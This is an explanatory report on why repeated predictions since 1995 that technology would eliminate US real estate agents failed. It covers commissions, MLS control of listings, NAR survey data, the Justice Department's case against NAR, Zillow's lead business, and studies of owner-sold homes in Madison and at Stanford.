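# Why predictions that real estate agents would disappear kept failing

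## How a home is sold in the United States and how agents are paid

Real estate agents help people buy, sell or rent property for a fee, and in the United States they need a state license. Since the mid-1990s, forecasters have said that some new technology would make agents unnecessary in home sales, pointing first to websites that list houses for sale, then to cut-price firms, then to companies that use algorithms to buy houses, and now to AI. They expected what is usually called disintermediation, in which buyers and sellers deal directly with each other without a middleman. So far it has not happened. In the year to June 2026, 92% of American sellers used an agent, the highest share on record. Most explanations of that figure involve how a house changes hands and where the fee goes.

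### Agents, brokerages and listings

Two agents usually take part in a sale. The listing agent works for the seller, and the buyer's agent works with the buyer. Until the 1990s, the buyer's agent was commonly a subagent of the listing agent and so owed loyalty to the seller. Most states then rewrote their laws, and by 2007 a buyer's agent more often owed loyalty to the buyer alone, according to *Improving Competition in Real Estate Transactions* (2007), a paper the US government wrote for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In practice, it can still be unclear whom an agent represents. TexasLawHelp, a legal aid site, advises buyers to assume that an agent represents the seller unless they have specifically hired that agent themselves.

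Each agent works under a brokerage, a licensed firm that is legally responsible for its agents. A broker holds a higher license than a sales agent and may run a brokerage. A sales agent must work under one, according to *Real Estate Brokers and Sales Agents*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics profile of the occupation. The brokerage typically supplies a brand, advertising, training and perhaps a desk. In this report, as in everyday speech, "agent" means either kind of license holder.

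Many agents also belong to the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the trade association, which had 1,438,569 members in mid-2026 and publishes much of the data on the business. Only its members may call themselves Realtors. Most agents are independent contractors, not employees. In *NAR Reports Realtors® Remain Resilient Through Tides of Change*, an account of the association's 2026 Member Profile, Larsen (2026) reported that 86% of Realtors have that status at their firm. The typical member completed only nine "transaction sides" in 2025 (National Association of Realtors, 2026). A side is either the seller's half or the buyer's half of one sale.

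Agents find each other's listings through a multiple listing service (MLS), a shared regional database of homes for sale run by brokers. About 900 MLSs were affiliated with the National Association of Realtors (NAR) in 2005, each a private body with its own rules, according to *Real Estate Brokerage* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Agents who belong to an MLS can search all of it, including past sales. The public mostly sees the same houses on a portal, a public website of home listings such as Zillow or Realtor.com.

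### One sale, from listing to closing

The owner of a house that will sell for $400,000 first chooses a listing agent, often without much comparison. In a 2006 NAR survey, most sellers had contacted only one agent. The owner and agent then sign a listing agreement, which sets the commission (the agents' fee, usually a percentage of the sale price) and how long the agent has to find a buyer. It also covers how the house will appear in the MLS and what marketing the agent will do.

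Under the most common form of agreement, an "exclusive right to sell", the owner owes the commission if the house sells during the listing period, no matter who found the buyer, even if the buyer is a neighbor who knocked on the door. A less common form, the "exclusive agency" listing, lets owners who find their own buyer pay a reduced commission or none.

Next, the agent looks up what similar houses nearby have sold for, adjusts for differences such as an extra bathroom, and recommends an asking price. The owner decides, and in this case asks for $410,000. The agent also advises on which repairs are worth making, what to clear out, and when to have the photographs taken. The owner pays painters and roofers to do the physical work.

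The agent then enters the house in the MLS, which most MLSs require within about one to three days of the signed agreement. The entry includes a detailed description, the asking price and the name of the listing brokerage. Until 2024 it also included an offer of compensation, the share of the commission promised to the buyer's agent. Critics blamed these offers for steering, in which agents guide buyers away from homes that would earn the agents less. Most MLSs no longer display such offers, according to Monestier's *The Ultimate Buyer's Guide*, a law school's handbook for house hunters.

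Buyers may find the house on a portal before any agent mentions it, but someone still has to let them in to see it. The listing agent may hold an open house, and buyer's agents bring their clients for private visits. Under a rule in force since August 17, 2024, a buyer working with a Realtor must sign a written agreement before such a visit that sets out the agent's services and pay. The buyer and agent can change it later if both agree, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Consumer Guide to Written Buyer Agreements*.

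When one of these buyers wants the house, the buyer's agent looks up comparable sales, suggests a price and prepares a written offer, say for $390,000. The listing agent takes the offer to the owner, helps weigh it against any others, and returns with a counteroffer. After a round or two, the two sides agree on $400,000 and sign a contract. The house is now "under contract" but not yet sold. The contract usually contains contingencies, which are conditions that must be met before the buyer is obliged to complete the purchase. Other people check these conditions over the following weeks.

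The buyer chooses and pays an inspector, who should have no stake in the sale, to examine the physical condition of the house. If the inspector finds a cracked foundation and the contract is contingent on a satisfactory inspection, the buyer can cancel without penalty, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Schedule a home inspection*. If the only problem is a worn roof, the buyer will more likely ask the seller to fix it or give a credit for the cost. The agents then negotiate the credit, which is not part of the inspector's job.

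When a buyer needs a mortgage, the lender hires an appraiser to check whether the house is worth the money. The appraiser estimates its market value from its size and condition and from recent sales nearby, as Wells Fargo describes in *What is a home appraisal and inspection?* An inspection is a separate step, and lenders always require an appraisal but not always an inspection, according to *What to Expect with a Home Inspection* by Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. If the appraiser finds that the house needs a major repair, the lender can require the repair before issuing the loan. Agents have no say over whether the lender approves the loan, but they help the buyer show early on that a loan of the right size is likely, and they follow up on deadlines.

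A title company searches the legal records to check that the seller owns the house free of other people's claims, and sells insurance against anything the search missed. Most lenders require the buyer to purchase a policy that protects the loan. A second policy, which protects the buyer's own stake, is optional. A surveyor may check where the property lines run.

The sale ends at the closing. A settlement agent, who is not a real estate agent, collects the buyer's and lender's money and pays it out. In most of the country this person comes from a title insurance company. In much of the West it is an escrow agent, and the parties usually sign separately, while some states in the Northeast and South require each side to have a closing attorney, according to the CFPB's *Shop for title insurance and other closing services*. The seller signs the deed, the document that transfers ownership, and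 the settlement agent files it with the county. The CFPB's *What can I expect in the mortgage closing process?* describes the rest of the paperwork. The real estate agents have little to do at the closing, but many attend, and they receive their commission then.

No law requires buyers or sellers to use an agent. When a home is "for sale by owner", the seller sets the price, advertises, shows the house and negotiates without an agent, though the buyer may still have one. The inspector, appraiser, lender and title company do the same jobs as in a sale with agents. The disintermediation that forecasters had in mind would remove the agents but keep most of these other participants.

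### Where the money goes

For a long time the seller paid one commission, often 5% to 6% of the price, which the listing agent's side and the buyer's agent's side split, as Michigan Public's *Homebuyers and sellers say agents' cuts are too big* (2025) describes. An even split was common, but a listing agent might offer the buyer's side 60% in a slow market to attract buyers, and only 40% in a hot one.

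A total commission of 5%, or 2.5% for each side, is a fair round number for a $400,000 house and comes to $20,000. Redfin, a large brokerage, found in its own data on closed sales that the average buyer's agent commission was 2.42% in the third quarter of 2025 (*The Average Buyer's Agent Commission has Risen Slightly Since New NAR Rules*, 2025). For homes under $500,000, the average in the same analysis was 2.52%, according to WRE News' *Average Buyer's Agent Commission Up Slightly Since New NAR Rules* (2025).

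The commission goes to the two brokerages, and each pays its agent a share on terms that the agent and brokerage have agreed. These terms vary widely and there is no official figure for the typical cut, so the 30% in the table is only an illustration.

| On a $400,000 sale | Seller's side | Buyer's side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, at 2.5% a side | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Brokerage keeps, at 30% | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
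| Agent receives | $7,000 | $7,000 | $14,000 |

The last row is before the agent's expenses and taxes. Some brokerages take a flat fee from each transaction instead of a percentage. United Real Estate does this, as McGuire (2026) reported in *$1 Billion Paid to Agents*, so its agents keep nearly all of a large commission and a smaller share of a small one.

*A landmark lawsuit was supposed to help homebuyers save money* (Ostrowski, 2026) reminds buyers that commission rates are negotiable. In July 2026, Clever Real Estate surveyed 500 Americans who had sold a home in the previous two years. Only 33% of those who had used an agent had asked for a lower commission, according to *Only 1 in 3 sellers are negotiating agent commissions* (Dickerson, 2026). At 6%, the commission on the $400,000 house would have been $24,000.

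Who pays the buyer's agent is less settled than it used to be. In the traditional arrangement, the whole $20,000 comes out of the seller's proceeds at closing, so the buyer doesn't pay an agent directly, although some of the cost is probably included in the price of the house. Sellers may still pay this way. But in a survey published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), 53% of housing counselors, who advise people on buying a home, said that sellers "never", "rarely" or only "sometimes" cover the buyer's agent's fee. When the seller declines, the buyer in this example needs another $10,000 for the agent, on top of the down payment and other closing costs.

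All of these sums depend on the sale going through. If the listing period ends without a buyer, the owner ordinarily owes no commission, and the listing agent goes unpaid for weeks of work and perhaps loses the money spent on photographs and advertising. The same goes for a buyer's agent who drives a couple around for three months before they decide to keep renting. Commissions on completed sales have to cover the time spent on the ones that failed. Agents also pay their own expenses in the meantime, and the median Realtor's business expenses were $9,530 in 2025, according to Larsen, with the car as the largest item.

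Most of the other professionals are paid even if the sale falls through. If the buyer of the $400,000 house cancels because of the foundation, the inspector has normally been paid already, while both agents get nothing. The CFPB warns buyers against inspectors who are paid only at closing, because they might play down defects.

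## What was predicted since 1995 and what happened

In the mid-1990s, the 6% fee for bringing a buyer and a seller together looked easy for websites to undercut. Agents earned their fee partly by knowing which houses were for sale and what similar ones had sold for, and websites could publish that information for free. Few forecasters who reasoned this way wrote that agents would disappear. Most made narrower claims, which journalists then shortened, and not all of those claims failed.

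### Gates on middlemen

Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, gave the general idea its widest audience in *The Road Ahead* (1995). He expected the "information highway" to become the "universal middleman" for all the goods in the world. Buyers would tell their computers to find the best price or haggle with the sellers' computers, and buyer and seller would often be "the only humans involved in a transaction". The reasoning was that if finding a seller, comparing prices and moving the money all cost next to nothing, nobody has much reason to pay a person to do them. Elon University's database of early internet predictions reproduces the main passage.

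The passage is about goods in general, not houses, and Gates hedged it. In another extract in the Elon University database, he wrote that middlemen would have to "contribute real value" to earn a commission, but that those who did would thrive because the network would let them reach customers everywhere. He set no deadline, and in a later chapter, which Elon University also reproduces, he expected many years to pass before shoppers used the network enough to leave "significantly fewer middlemen".

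The Economist's *The Middle shall inherit cyberspace, not the meek*, which appeared soon after the book, summarized all this as consumers buying whatever they want "with no need of middlemen". It found the prediction plausible only at first glance and, as its title suggests, argued that middlemen would prosper online.

### Baen and Guttery's downsizing

The forecast that later writers kept returning to was specific to houses and came from *The Coming Downsizing in Real Estate* (Baen and Guttery, 1996). The Real Estate Center at Texas A&M University published this working paper when about 17% of North Americans aged 16 or over had internet access.

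Baen and Guttery compared American agents' commissions of 6% to 7% with the 3% to 4% charged in South Africa and New Zealand and the 3% charged in Britain. Nobody had shown that Americans got better service. They concluded that Americans were paying extra for scarce information, which agents controlled through NAR and its MLSs. They expected that extra payment to shrink once listings, sale prices and tax records were on the web. Buyers would look at photographs online and visit fewer houses, contracts would be sent electronically, and each agent could handle more sales in a year, so the trade would need fewer agents.

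The list of changes they expected included a "gradual decline in the total number of active real estate agents" and a fall in commissions, with a fixed fee per sale becoming the norm. Agents would also spend far less time face to face with customers. Baen and Guttery drew the change as a pair of diagrams. The twentieth-century sale had more than 16 participants and service providers, and the twenty-first-century sale had about five. Apart from writing that complete market information would reach everyone "shortly", they gave no dates. They did put prices on a $100,000 house:

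| Cost on a $100,000 home | In 1996 | As forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' commission | $6,000 | $3,500 |
| Loan application and origination | $1,350 | $200 |
| Title insurance and miscellaneous | $1,200 | $300 |
| Appraisal and home inspection | $450 | $25 |
| One year's mortgage servicing | $250 | $0 |
| Total | $9,250 | $4,025 |
| Time to close | 4–6 weeks | 10 days |

The $3,500 is the weakest number here. Baen and Guttery assumed that American fees would fall to the level of other countries, rather than working out how the web would change an agent's costs. Busier agents would also mean fewer agents only if the number of sales stayed about the same and newcomers stayed out. Newcomers had little reason to stay out, since anyone with a state license could join the trade.

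Baen and Guttery softened their wording slightly in the journal version, *The Coming Downsizing of Real Estate* (1997). They wrote that employment "should" decline significantly, where the working paper had "will", and that buyers and sellers "may eventually" receive the money that agents, lenders and appraisers lost. The press was less cautious, and they quoted a January 1996 *Dallas Observer* article whose headline had agents facing "Extinction in an Information-Rich Century 21", a pun on the name of a brokerage chain.

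### Three scenarios and some falling fees

Crowston and Wigand, who study how organizations use computers, took up the question next in *Real Estate War in Cyberspace*. They chose real estate as a test case for online commerce because the industry depends on information and employs many people who connect buyers and sellers without buying or selling anything themselves.

Myers and Crowston (2004), in *Will real estate agents survive?*, used interviews and surveys from the United States and New Zealand to describe three possible futures, each based on a different view of the industry. Someone who looks only at costs will expect buyers and sellers to find each other online and drop the agent to save the fee. Someone who looks at rules and institutions will expect agents to hold their position, because they run the MLS and can keep owners' own listings out of it. Someone who looks at personal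 relationships will expect that agents might even gain, because email and mobile phones let them keep up with more clients, who still want a person they trust to interpret the data and recommend a lawyer.

Myers and Crowston thought a fundamental transformation was "just around the corner". In New Zealand, they expected many agents to struggle, some to lose their jobs, and a smaller number to use the technology to serve more customers. The outcome in the United States looks more like the future in which agents use their institutional advantages, and Myers and Crowston had explained why it might. There were many websites for owners selling their own homes, but none had enough houses to attract many buyers, and many had folded. Agents' sites could take their listings straight from the MLS. Most owners were selling a single house and had little chance to get good at it.

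Some commentators of the period had already moved from predicting that agents would disappear to predicting lower fees. Techdirt's *Disintermediation And Reintermediation Online* (2004) observed that most people began looking for a home online and went to a broker later, which was helping to drive commissions down. It said brokers would have to sell higher-level services to customers who already knew the basics. Houle, in *Disintermediation*, told readers to say goodbye to the 6% commission. He argued by analogy with stockbroking and travel agencies, which the internet had already remade, that any business that kept market information to itself would have to redefine itself "sooner or later". He gave no date, so his forecast is hard to prove wrong.

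### The doubters

While outsiders were predicting how the web would affect agents, real estate firms were starting to use it. Muhanna (2000), in *E-Commerce in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry*, surveyed 150 real estate firms and found that the number using the internet rose 50% during the second and third quarters of 1999. The firms saw it as a cheap way to attract new buyers.

Muhanna and Wolf (2002), in *The Impact of E-commerce on the Real Estate Industry*, revisited Baen and Guttery's forecast five years after its publication. Bureau of Labor Statistics data showed that the industry had grown steadily instead of declining as Baen and Guttery had expected, and Muhanna and Wolf concluded that the internet might be less disruptive than people had thought. Their reasons included the nature of a house as a product, the work agents do beyond passing on information, and NAR's lobbying of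 state and local governments. These reasons have held up better than the growth data, which were weak evidence because most of the American economy was growing in those years.

*Information technologies reshaping the real estate landscape in unexpected ways* (2006), Penn State University's summary of a longer study by Sawyer, Wigand and Crowston, reports that 2% of agents used computers in 1995 and 97% used information technology in 2005. Over the same ten years, the number of agents rose, and so did the number of people involved in each sale, contrary to Baen and Guttery's diagram, which showed five participants. Sawyer's explanation was that the amount of relevant information had grown so much that it took more specialists to make sense of it.

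*The Disintermediation That Wasn't* (2005), published in the newsletter Early Indications, called the logic of Baen and Guttery's argument strong "even in hindsight" and then asked why it had failed. One reason was that much of what a buyer wants to know about a house was in no standard database, and the real estate trade controlled who could use the databases that did exist. Another was the trust between buyers and their agents. The newsletter's author had recently sold a house to a man who had been working with one buyer's agent for nearly a year, and doubted that any website could have come between them.

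### Frey and Osborne's 97% and 86%

The best-known estimates came from Frey and Osborne at Oxford. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. They gave real estate brokers a probability of 0.97, ranking them 663rd from safest to most exposed, and real estate sales agents 0.86, ranking them 497th. They classed occupations above 0.7 as high risk, and these accounted for 47% of all American jobs.

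With a group of machine learning researchers, they first labeled 70 occupations they felt confident about, using the task descriptions in O\*NET, a Labor Department database of occupations. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 if not. They then took nine O\*NET ratings for every occupation, chosen to capture what computers were bad at: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces, originality, fine arts, social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others. Finally, they trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labeled examples, to predict the labels from the nine ratings, and ran it on all 702 occupations.

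The classifier turns an occupation's ratings into a single score, f, and converts the score into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of zero gives a probability of one half. The brokers' 0.97 corresponds to a score of about 3.5, and the sales agents' 0.86 to about 1.8.

Frey and Osborne tested their classifier by training it on half of the labeled occupations and testing it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation they had labeled automatable and one they had not, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. This is good agreement with the researchers' own labels, but it is no evidence about which jobs will disappear, because there were no outcomes to test against.

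Neither real estate occupation was among the 70, so their probabilities come entirely from the nine ratings. None of those ratings covers whether the law requires a license, who is responsible for mistakes, or how the worker earns a fee. The gap between the two probabilities is another reason for caution, because brokers and sales agents do much the same work, yet brokers, who hold the higher license, got the higher probability of automation.

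*Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, from the American Action Forum, lists cases where Frey and Osborne's classifier contradicted the labels used to train it. They had labeled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the classifier gave servers a 94% probability of automation. They had labeled surveyors and judicial law clerks as automatable, but it gave those occupations 38% and 41%. Frey and Osborne had treated the labels as imperfect and expected the classifier to correct some of them. That may be right, but then nobody can tell whether the 97% for real estate brokers is a correction or an error.

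Frey and Osborne's probabilities describe what technology could do over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and they wrote that they were not forecasting job losses. They left out wages, regulation and public acceptance, any of which might slow automation. Journalists mostly omitted these limits. Fortune wrote in April 2016 that real estate brokers, brokerage clerks and telemarketers "will all lose their jobs in the near future". CIO Dive reported that Frey gave brokers a chance of more than 97% of complete automation within ten years. Estates Gazette, a British property magazine, added a 2030 deadline to Frey and Osborne's list and gave the brokers' rank of 663 to "real estate agents".

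The technical claim covers a decade or two from 2013, so it remains open until 2033. The version Fortune published has failed after more than ten years.

Frey and Osborne contrasted their approach with that of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose economists project employment from past staffing patterns and assume that technology will keep changing at its normal pace. The Bureau's projections for 2010 to 2020 showed net growth across the major occupations, and it expected employment of brokers and sales agents to grow 11% between 2012 and 2022. This method got the direction right, but it would probably miss a real break from past trends because the economists assume there won't be one. A later projection put growth at about 3% by 2034, according to *Real Estate Sales Agents*, a page on a website that republishes the Bureau's figures.

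### Four claims inside one forecast

The prediction that real estate agents would disappear combines four claims that can come true separately. Software or customers may take over agents' tasks, commissions may fall, fewer people may work as agents, and fewer sales may involve an agent. Forecasters were most accurate about tasks and least accurate about how many sales would involve an agent.

Baen and Guttery were largely right, and early, about how technology would change agents' tasks. In NAR surveys, the share of buyers who used the internet to search for a home rose from 2% in 1995 to 77% in 2005. In 2001, about 8% of buyers first found the house they bought online and 48% found it through an agent. The online share reached 24% by 2005 and about half by the end of the 2010s, when the agents' share had dropped below 30%. Electronic contracts, extensive interior photographs and public sale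 prices also arrived more or less as Baen and Guttery had described. But they wrongly expected agents to lose their jobs as these tasks moved online. Buyers who had found their own house still hired an agent to show it, suggest a price, negotiate and keep track of deadlines. Closings did not shrink to ten days as predicted, and they still involve inspectors, appraisers and title companies.

Commissions have fallen, but less than Baen and Guttery predicted. The average dropped from the customary 6% to 5.1% by 2004, according to Early Indications, and is still about 5%, compared with 3.5% in their table. They also expected fixed fees to become the norm, but these are still the exception.

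The prediction about the number of agents is harder to check, because that number follows the housing market. Baen and Guttery counted an average of about 700,000 full-time agents and property managers a year between 1980 and 1993. NAR had a little over 700,000 members in the mid-1990s and about 1.36 million in 2006, at the top of the housing boom. Then sales collapsed, and by 2012 membership had fallen to about a million. In a comparison of those last two dates, Baen and Guttery's forecast would have seemed to be coming true. Membership then climbed to about 1.58 million in 2022 and fell to about 1.44 million by mid-2026, after mortgage rates had risen and sales had slowed. Comparing any two dates can therefore mislead, but even at the bottom of the worst slump, the point most favorable to the forecast, NAR had far more members than before the web.

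Membership figures overstate how much work agents do, since the typical member closes few sales a year. Payroll data understate it, because they leave out the self-employed, who are most of the trade. The Bureau counted 190,600 employed sales agents in 2024 and, according to *Real Estate Brokers*, a page on the same website, 49,590 employed brokers. Neither source shows the long decline that Baen and Guttery expected. But neither measures hours, and agents may do less work per sale than they used to even though there are more of them.

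### How many sales use an agent

The prediction that fewer sales would involve an agent matters most for disintermediation, and it failed most clearly. It seemed plausible at the end of the 1990s. Myers and Crowston reported that brokers still controlled four out of five sales but that the number of homes sold by their owners had been increasing. About one sale in six was for sale by owner in those years. The for-sale-by-owner share then fell for most of the next quarter century, reaching a record low of 5% in the National Association of Realtors' *2025 Profile of Home Buyers and Sellers* (2025).

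The association has tracked buyers and sellers since 1981. Its surveys show agents gaining on both sides of the sale during the years when the public got access to the listings:

| Survey | Sellers who used an agent | Buyers who used an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | about 80% | 69% |
| 2005 | 85% | 77% |
| 2022 | 87% | 86% |
| 2025 | 91% | 88% |
| 2026 | 92% | 90% |

The 2022 row is from GAAR's *NAR 2022 Profile of Home Buyers and Sellers* (2022), a local Realtors' association's account of the national survey. The buyers' figure for 2025 is from Catarevas (2025), *Overwhelming Majority of Buyers/Sellers Want Representation*. The rise among buyers is harder to reconcile with the forecasts, because buyers could now find houses without help, yet the share who used an agent rose by 21 points.

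*First-time buyer share inches up as cash purchases hit record* (Once, 2026) reports the latest figures, from NAR's 2026 survey, which drew responses from 7,125 people who had bought a primary home between July 2025 and June 2026. The record 92% for sellers comes from this survey. Of all buyers, 90% had used an agent, compared with 93% of those who bought previously owned homes. The overall share is lower because people who buy a new house can deal directly with the builder's sales staff.

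NAR has an obvious interest in these numbers. In GAAR's *NAR 2025 Profile of Home Buyers and Sellers* (2025), NAR's deputy chief economist, Jessica Lautz, said agents "remain indispensable" when presenting the previous year's results. That interest does not make the figure wrong, but NAR's survey method could push it upward. In 2024 about 168,000 buyers received the questionnaire and about 5,400 replied. Nobody knows whether people who sold without an agent are less likely to answer a survey from an agents' association.

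Another limit is that the survey samples only buyers, so the sellers in it are people who sold one home and bought another. It misses heirs selling a parent's house, owners who moved into a rental, and landlords selling to other landlords. It also leaves out purchases of second homes and investment properties. Some of these groups probably sell directly more often than a family moving across town. And a seller who pays a discount brokerage a few hundred dollars just to list the house in the MLS counts as having used an agent, the same as one who pays full commission for months of work.

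Sampling error matters much less than these choices. The published margin of error, 1.16 percentage points, applies to a question that splits the sample in half. For an answer near 92% the margin is smaller, roughly 0.7 points if every repeat buyer had also sold a home. The rise from 91% to 92% is too small to mean much, because the difference between two such surveys has a margin of about one point and both figures are rounded. The record is best read as a share about as high as it has ever been.

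NAR also ran the earlier surveys, with the same interest and the same method of starting from buyers. A constant bias would raise every figure without affecting the change since 2001. For the true figures to have declined as the forecasters expected, the bias would have had to grow by more than 12 points among sellers and more than 21 among buyers.

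## Listings on the internet and the websites that sell leads to agents

Baen and Guttery's forecast, like most of the later ones, assumed that people paid agents for scarce information and would need them less once it was online. Listings do provide information, but they are also entries in a database that brokers run. Hardly anyone new gained the right to add entries when the web made copies of them public.

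### Who controls a listing

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2008) describes a multiple listing service (MLS) as a joint venture of nearly all the brokers in an area. A broker outside the MLS cannot promise sellers that all the local agents will see their house, or promise buyers the full choice of houses, so in practice brokers have to join and obey the rules it sets. An owner who sells without an agent cannot join. Some brokers will list an owner's house on the MLS for a flat fee and do nothing else, but by 2007 eight states had laws against selling that service on its own.

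The listings that the public sees online are copies. Under a NAR policy called Internet Data Exchange, brokers show one another's listings on their own websites, and portals take feeds from MLSs and brokerages. Zillow has a database of about 173 million American homes, but it depends on these feeds to know which are for sale. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to investors, lists any change in its "rights to use or timely access listing data" and any new rule from NAR or the MLSs among the main risks to the business.

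### The Justice Department's case against NAR

In the early 2000s, some brokers began letting customers search the MLS on password-protected sites, which NAR called virtual office websites. Like other brokers, they held licenses, belonged to the MLS, took buyers to see houses and earned commissions. They spent less time on each customer because customers did their own searching, and some passed on part of the savings through lower commissions or rebates. According to a study for the court case, one sizeable firm of this kind closed many more sales per agent than its traditional competitors.

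In May 2003 NAR adopted a policy that let any broker withhold listings from all of these websites or from a single competitor's. Brokers had no such right when a rival agent gave their listings to a buyer by hand, mail, fax or email. The policy also barred the online brokers from referring customers to other agents for a fee.

The Justice Department found more than fifty cases in fourteen markets of brokers using their new right to withhold listings, even though its investigation had become public within months of the policy. In Emporia, Kansas, almost all the brokers filled out the forms in the same room at the same time. When it announced the settlement, the Justice Department (2008) said that every broker in one community had withheld listings from the only such website, which then had to shut down.

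The Justice Department sued NAR under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, on September 8, 2005. That same day NAR replaced the policy with a milder one. Brokers could no longer single out a competitor, but they could still withhold their listings from all online brokers. NAR also reinterpreted its membership rule to exclude firms that only referred customers. NAR argued that it had not forced anyone to withhold listings. In November 2006 the judge refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the test was whether competition suffered, not whether NAR had compelled any broker.

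The two sides settled on May 27, 2008, six weeks before the trial date. NAR agreed to repeal both policies, to stop members from withholding listings from online brokers, and to keep MLSs from excluding a broker because of its business model. The terms ran for ten years. There was no fine, because the law does not provide for one in this type of case. Inman (2008), a real estate news service, quoted a department official calling the deal "a full success" and NAR's president calling it "a win-win". The two sides were still arguing over what the settlement meant in 2019, when the Justice Department (2019) filed a statement in another lawsuit to correct what it called NAR's "inaccurate portrayal" of it.

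The case is strong evidence that some brokers used their control of listings to hold back cheaper rivals, but weaker evidence that this control kept agents in business. The firms that gained from the settlement were also brokers, so a complete victory for them would have changed which agents people used and what they paid, without removing agents from the sale. The share of sellers and buyers who hired agents also kept rising after 2008, when it should have fallen if hidden listings had been the main reason people hired them.

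### How a portal earns its money

Portals let anyone search listings for free and charge the agents. When a buyer on Zillow asks about a house or requests a visit, Zillow sends the enquiry, called a lead, to an agent who pays for it. Under the long-running Premier Agent program, agents buy advertising in the areas they choose and receive leads in return. They pay whether or not any lead ends in a sale.

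Zillow is now replacing that arrangement with one called Zillow Preferred, in which selected agents pay only when a sale closes. About two-thirds of buyer enquiries went to these agents in the third quarter of 2026, up from about a third a year earlier, and Zillow expects all of them to by mid-2027 (Sanders, 2026, *Zillow Group Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). The company said it earns 35% more per enquiry this way. This closely resembles the business that NAR tried to ban in 2003, in which a website prepares buyers and then hands them to an agent for a fee.

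Zillow Group (2026) reported revenue of $2.6 billion for 2025, up 16%. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $724 million, of which $419 million, or 58%, came from the part of the business that includes agents' payments for enquiries. Revenue from that part fell 4% from a year earlier as mortgage rates rose and the switch to payment at closing delayed some income.

Agents pay for enquiries only because some lead to a commission. The buyer's side of the $400,000 sale described earlier earns $10,000. If one enquiry in twenty led to such a sale (a made-up figure, since the rate varies a great deal), each would be worth $500 to the agent's side before any costs, and no sensible agent would pay more. If buyers stopped using agents, the same enquiry would be worth nothing. A portal that is paid at closing depends on the commission even more directly. The company with the largest audience of home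 buyers would therefore lose most of its income, and put its supply of listings at risk, if it pushed agents out as forecasters might have expected.

Zillow's other income is growing. Rentals brought in 30% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 21% two years earlier, and mortgage revenue rose 32% in a year. A portal that earned most of its revenue from rentals and mortgages would have less to lose if homes sold without agents. For now, though, Zillow is becoming more involved in agents' business. It estimates that agents who use its products take part in 80% of home sales, Inman (2026) reported. Some agents are unhappy with its position. Larsen (2026) reported in *Zillow Must Face Antitrust Claims From Agent* that in September 2026 a federal judge allowed an agent's antitrust claims against the company to proceed.

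### A website for owners in Madison, Wisconsin

The owners of a website that earns nothing from agents have no such reason to protect them. Two women in Madison started one, FSBOMadison.com ("for sale by owner"), in 1998 with nine houses from newspaper ads and one that belonged to a founder. Sellers paid a flat fee, $150 for most of the period, for six months online and a yard sign. The site soon became practically the only one of its kind in the city, so it avoided the usual problem of owners' websites, which is having too few houses to attract buyers.

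Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné (2007), in *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms*, combined the site's records with those of the local MLS and the city assessor. This gave them the history of 15,606 listings of single-family homes between 1998 and 2004, from the first advertisement to the sale or withdrawal. By 2004, about a quarter of the sellers in their data were starting on the owners' site. Over the whole period, the two routes ended like this:

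| Where the owner first listed | Listings | Sold by that route | Switched, then sold | Did not sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an agent, on the MLS | 12,468 | 86.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| FSBOMadison.com | 3,138 | 68.6% | 22.2% | 9.2% |

Comparing prices was harder, because owners who chose the site may have had different houses or temperaments from those who used agents. Houses on the site sold for about 11% more than those sold through agents, partly because the site grew while prices were rising. Adjusting for the date of sale cut the difference to 4%, and also adjusting for the features of the house and its neighborhood cut it to about 3%.

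The sellers themselves might also differ, since patient people and good bargainers might be more willing to sell alone and would get better prices anyway. Hendel and colleagues therefore looked at 216 sellers who had sold at least two properties and had used both routes. For the same seller, the price was statistically no different with or without an agent. They also looked at agents selling their own houses, since ordinary owners are unlikely to bargain better than professionals. The agents earned a premium similar to the one on the owners' site, so bargaining skill could account for all of the site's premium. None of these tests showed that an agent and an MLS listing brought a higher price.

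Agents sold houses faster. Owners who started on the site took about 20 days longer on average and were about 10 percentage points less likely to sell within 60 days. Most of the delay came from owners who gave up on the site and hired an agent. They took about 69 days longer than sellers who had started with an agent, but they did not get lower prices. An owner in no hurry could try the cheaper site first, probably without losing money.

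Sellers who used an agent paid a 6% commission but got no higher price, so the fee bought only speed and convenience. On a $400,000 house the commission was $24,000, while the website cost $150, although an owner whose buyer had an agent often paid that agent 3% and so saved only half. Yet three-quarters of sellers still went straight to an agent. Hendel and colleagues suggested that either most people found the service worth the money or news of the website was still spreading. Nevo told Mims (2010), in *The Superfluousness of Realtors*, that owners' sites and the MLS would continue to exist side by side. Sales by owner have since declined steadily across the country, which counts against the explanation that people only needed to hear about the website.

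Madison may be unusual because it is a college town and a state capital, and the site did best in neighborhoods near the campus. The data also stop in 2004, before the housing market declined, and selling alone is probably much harder when buyers are scarce.

### Agents without the MLS at Stanford

In Madison, sellers who hired an agent also got into the MLS, so prices there don't separate the agent's contribution from the listing's. Bernheim and Meer (2008), in *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?*, studied a market where the two were separate. It consists of about 800 homes on land owned by Stanford University, which only faculty and some senior staff may buy. The university's housing office advertises all of them for free, so a seller who hires an agent gets advice, promotion and negotiation, but no better access to the listings.

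Bernheim and Meer's data covered 755 sales between 1980 and early 2008, 133 of them with a seller's agent. Homes sold through agents went for 43% more, but they were also larger and better. When Bernheim and Meer compared houses of similar size, age, number of bedrooms, neighborhood and other recorded features, the difference was practically zero. They then compared sales of the same house, using the 189 homes that had sold more than once, to remove the effect of features that databases don't record, such as the view. In that comparison, using an agent lowered the price by between 5.9% and 7.7%.

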